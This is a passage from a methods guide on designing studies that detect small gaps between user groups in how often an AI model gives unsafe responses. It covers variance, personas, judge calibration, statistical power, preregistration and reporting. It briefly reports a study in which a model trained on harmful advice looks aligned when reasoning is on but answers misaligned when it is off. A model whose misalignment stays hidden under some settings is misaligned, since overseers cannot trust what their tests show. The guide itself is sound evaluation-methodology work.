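The prompt and persona parts use the earlier formulas for paired prompts and for $K$ personas per group. In the part for human labels, $N_g$ is the number of group $g$'s responses that the judge passes, $w_g$ is their share of all the group's responses, $u_g$ is the share of them that are unsafe, and $m$ is the number of them that people check.

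As an illustration, assume that the groups' results differ on 10 percent of the prompts, that personas within a group vary by 1 point, and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.90 for both groups:

| Source of error | Variance (squared points) | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts, including run noise | 0.83 | 78% |
| Personas | 0.10 | 9% |
| Human labels | 0.13 | 12% |
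| Total | 1.06 | |

The standard error is 1.03 points, which gives an 83 percent chance of detecting a three-point gap. People label about 1,185 responses, roughly half the total. With a weaker judge (0.95 and 0.80), the standard error would be 1.08 points and the chance of detection would be 79 percent. If the personas varied by 2 points instead of 1, the chance would be 73 percent.

The tester can't check that last assumption very well, because with 60 prompts per persona, chance alone moves a single persona's score by about three points, enough to hide a true spread of one. The tester should therefore compute the interval from the blocks. Each block gives an estimate of the gap, and the standard deviation of the 20 estimates, divided by $\sqrt{20}$, is the standard error. It includes the variation between personas, whatever its size, and accounts for reworded requests as long as all versions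 of a request are in the same block. The interval is slightly wider this way, because with only 20 blocks the multiplier is 2.09 instead of 1.96. That lowers the chance of detecting the gap from 83 to about 79 percent.

Earlier results seem to support spending much more of the budget on prompts than on the judge. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared versions of two small models before and after harmful training. The judge accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability in those comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. Messing found that judges dominated the error, but that was for an average score, where a judge's general leniency doesn't cancel out as it does in a comparison.

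Kaplan's figure is the better guide to noise in a gap. But it comes from having the judge score the same replies twice, which can't reveal bias, so the human labels are still necessary.

### Changing one choice at a time

| Change to the design | Standard error | Chance of detecting a three-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.03 | 83% |
| One persona per group | 1.72 | 41% |
| A separate set of 1,200 prompts for each group | 1.11 | 77% |
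| The 1,200 prompts split between the groups | 1.46 | 54% |
| No human labels, judge equally accurate for both groups | 1.06 | 70% |

Using one persona per group is the most harmful choice, and the tester can't detect the problem from the results. The tester couldn't estimate how much personas vary, and so would report a standard error of 0.98 instead of 1.72. If there were no gap between the populations, about 26 percent of such studies would still find a significant one.

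Using separate prompts for each group barely raises the standard error here, because the two groups' results differ on 10 percent of shared prompts, close to the 12 percent expected if they were unrelated. The bigger problem is that one set of prompts could be harder than the other. The tester would also have to write twice as many prompts.

The table understates the risk of leaving out the human labels because that row assumes a judge that is equally accurate for both groups. Under that assumption, the standard error hardly changes, and the true gap of 3 points appears as 2.6. But if the judge's sensitivity were 0.98 for A and 0.95 for B, a model that was 95 percent safe for both would appear to have a gap of 2.85 points, which would be statistically significant about 70 percent of the time.

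A larger study doesn't fix an omission of this kind. In Messing's analysis of votes on chatbot answers, ordinary 95 percent intervals from one judge and one prompt wording contained the true value reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78 percent of the time with 2,000, because the intervals had narrowed around one judge's ratings.

### Designs for other gaps

This table gives a small design for each gap size, with 80 percent power and group A at 95 percent. It keeps the same assumptions, except that for the ten-point gap the groups' results differ on 15 percent of prompts:

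| True gap | Largest standard error | Personas per group | Shared prompts | Responses labelled by people, both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 0.36 | 100 | 12,000 | about 7,800 |
| 2 points | 0.71 | 30 | 2,800 | about 2,200 |
| 3 points | 1.07 | 20 | 1,200 | about 1,200 |
| 5 points | 1.79 | 10 | 400 | about 370 |
| 10 points | 3.57 | 5 | 120 | all 240 |

Other combinations would work, and the cheapest depends on what prompts, personas and labels cost. For a ten-point gap, the tester doesn't need a judge, because a person can label 240 responses in a day.

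Measuring a one-point gap is harder because, even with enough data, the combined bias, including any from the human labels, has to be well under a point.

Kaplan's results show how much these numbers depend on the model and the test. With 30 questions in six wordings, each asked twice, Kaplan could detect a shift of about three points in a model that gave the desired answer 95 percent of the time. For models that did so 63 to 85 percent of the time, the smallest detectable shift on the same questions was roughly 6.5 to 11 points. On a set of 35 harmful requests, the part closest to a safety test, it was 11 to 23 points.

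### Missed gaps and false alarms

The conventional 5 percent threshold and 80 percent power treat a missed gap as less serious than a false alarm. Some people would reverse that for safety, arguing that even one point matters when a model has hundreds of millions of users. If 100 million of them belong to group B and one in 1,000 sends a harmful request each week, a one-point gap means 1,000 additional unsafe responses a week, which a small study could fail to detect.

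Serving more users makes a real gap more important but doesn't make the estimate of it more accurate. If the study above found a gap of one point, the interval would run from −1 to 3. By the same multiplication, group B might be getting anywhere from 1,000 fewer to 3,000 more unsafe responses a week than it would at A's rate. A developer who acts on that estimate may add safety training that makes the model refuse more of B's harmless requests, and will take staff away from gaps that are real.

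Both arguments are right, and which matters more depends on how many real gaps there are to find. Suppose a developer runs the study on 100 pairs of groups, and 20 of them have a true gap of three points while the other 80 have none:

| Threshold for raising an alarm | Real gaps found, of 20 | False alarms, of 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 13 | 1 |
| 5 percent | 17 | 4 |
| 10 percent | 18 | 8 |

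Moving from the 5 to the 10 percent threshold finds between one and two more real gaps but raises four more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if missing a real gap is about three times as bad as raising a false alarm. A bad design does far more harm than a poorly chosen threshold. With one persona per group and the misleading standard error of 0.98, the developer would find 15 real gaps and raise 21 false alarms.

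The developer doesn't have to respond to every alarm in the same way. An alarm at the 10 percent threshold could trigger a second study with new prompts and personas, and only a gap that is significant at 5 percent in the same direction would lead to retraining or a public claim. In the example, that would confirm about 15 of the 20 real gaps and, on average, fewer than one false one. The second study would be necessary for only about 26 of the 100 pairs. (It should also use a different judge.)

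Another option is to increase the study's power. Kaplan points out that a tester who considers misses the more serious error should do this. For 90 percent power, the standard error for a three-point gap has to be at most 0.93, which requires increasing every sample size by about a third. If a one-point gap matters to a company with hundreds of millions of users, it should run the study needed to detect one. It can afford to, since 7,800 labels at one minute each take 130 hours.

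### Pilots and tests with no true difference

The tester should run a pilot first if they don't know how often the groups' results differ, how accurate the judge is or how many responses will be unusable. Even a pilot with 200 prompts gives only a rough idea of how large the full study must be. If the results differ on 20 of those prompts, the 95 percent interval for the true share is 7 to 15 percent, so the full study could need from about 700 to 1,600 prompts.

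The tester can handle this with a rule set in advance, such as "if the groups' results differ on more than 12 percent of the first 400 prompts, use 1,600 prompts instead of 1,200". Because the rule depends on how often the results differ and not on which group is ahead, it gives the tester little opportunity to steer the result. Vaccaro's registration template allows such staged designs as long as the decision rules are set beforehand.

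Pilot results shouldn't count towards the final estimate if they influenced the choice of what to test. Kaplan first tried seven kinds of behaviour and selected the two with the clearest shifts. One of these fell by about 18 points in the pilot, but by 12 on newly written questions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government AI institutes, also recommends keeping tuning and final test items separate. It suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning, but calls the percentages a rule of thumb and covers tests of ability, not refusal. That split would be a poor one here, because a final set of 1,200 prompts would require writing 4,000 to 6,000 in total, and a few hundred are enough for a pilot.

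A test with no true difference checks whether the whole procedure finds no difference when none exists. Kaplan had every version of each model answer all the questions twice and compared the two sets of answers. On the three sets of questions, the 95 percent intervals excluded zero in 2, 1 and 0 of 40 comparisons, against about 2 of 40 expected by chance. For a population gap, the tester can run the prompts again for group A with 20 new personas, then analyse the two runs as if they came from different groups. One such test proves little, because even intervals half as wide as they should be would include zero two times out of three. Repeating it for several groups or models gives a more useful count of how often the intervals wrongly exclude zero.

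This test can't reveal a judge's bias against B, since B isn't in it. To look for that bias, the tester can show the judge the same stored response twice, once with A's version of the request and once with B's. Any systematic difference between the verdicts comes from the judge's reaction to the request or the persona. The tester can also introduce a known difference. Replacing 36 safe responses among B's 1,200 with unsafe ones should increase the estimated gap by about three points.

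Both groups' requests should go to the same server in mixed order. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's scores varied by up to about three points between servers, as much as the gap in question. Those differences may have been due to chance, since they were barely significant and lost significance when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, but mixing the order takes no extra effort.

### What to register in advance

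A preregistration for this study needs the items that any comparison of groups should fix, such as the exact prompts and the versions of the model and the judge. It also needs several that are specific to a small gap:

- the smallest gap that would matter, and what the tester will do if the interval lies above it, below it or across it
- the number of prompts, personas and labels, with any rule for changing them
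- the block analysis, and how the human labels will correct the judge's scores
- the model's reasoning setting and its limit on response length
- what happens to unusable responses, and how many of them would end the study

The reasoning setting can matter more than anything else on the list. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice that was 75 percent harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to questions about self-interest were indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer 30 points less often than the copy. A gap between user groups could also appear in only one setting, so the plan should test both or limit the claim to the one tested.

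Thomas and colleagues suggest a rule for unusable responses, such as rerunning once with identical settings before dropping the response, and a failure rate above which the researchers abandon the model. That rate has to be low in a study of a three-point gap, because if 2 percent of B's responses are missing, they could change B's score by up to two points.

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration necessary, because expense no longer stops researchers from trying again until they get the result they want. The arithmetic supports Vaccaro, since a tester who ran this study ten times on two equally safe groups would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant gap, and publishing the code wouldn't reveal the other nine attempts.

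The International Network's guide goes further than most registration templates because its definition of preregistration includes drafting and approving the report of results before the evaluators set up the model. For a gap study, that would mean writing the conclusion for each possible outcome in advance. Plans can still change after registration. Carro, Burnell and colleagues' *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, uses registration to make later changes visible and asks evaluators to document and justify them.

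### What a reader needs to check the result

| What the authors should publish | What a reader can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Safe, unsafe and missing responses for each group | Recompute both scores and see whether missing responses could explain the gap |
| The gap in each block | Recompute the standard error, including the variation between personas |
| The judge's verdicts against the human labels, separately for each group | Recompute the correction and see whether the judge favours a group |
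| The smallest gap the study could reliably detect | Tell a small gap from a weak study when the result isn't significant |
| The over-refusal rate for each group | See whether the model is simply more cautious with one of them |
| Results of the pilot and the no-difference tests, and the number of comparisons run | Judge how much searching came before the result |
| The registered plan and every change to it | Separate planned analyses from later ones |

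Researchers should also say which sources of error their interval includes. Messing reanalysed a leaderboard of AI agents on which the intervals counted only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. For 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, these intervals did not overlap. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between the software set-ups that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

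Studies need to report model versions in more detail than most do. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) includes a checklist that covers each judge's provider, model name, version, date and numerical precision, as well as a policy for rerunning the analysis if any of these change. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds to this list the scoring rubric and the instructions given to human labellers. In a study of a small gap, those instructions matter as much as the model version, because a slightly stricter definition of "unsafe" can move both scores by more than three points.

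If the authors skipped a step, they should say so. When *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks authors to "state whether" they met a condition, they must say explicitly that they did or didn't, or describe how they met it.

Authors can't always publish everything. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, lists three things that evaluators may need to withhold: safety-critical data, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test sets that could leak into training data. A set of 1,200 harmful requests could fall into all three categories. But readers can check nearly all the arithmetic without seeing the requests if they have a file with one row per response, giving the prompt's number and topic, the block, the group, the persona, the judge's verdict and any human label. Kaplan published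 scores and labels for each reply in this way and offers most of the text to researchers who sign an agreement.
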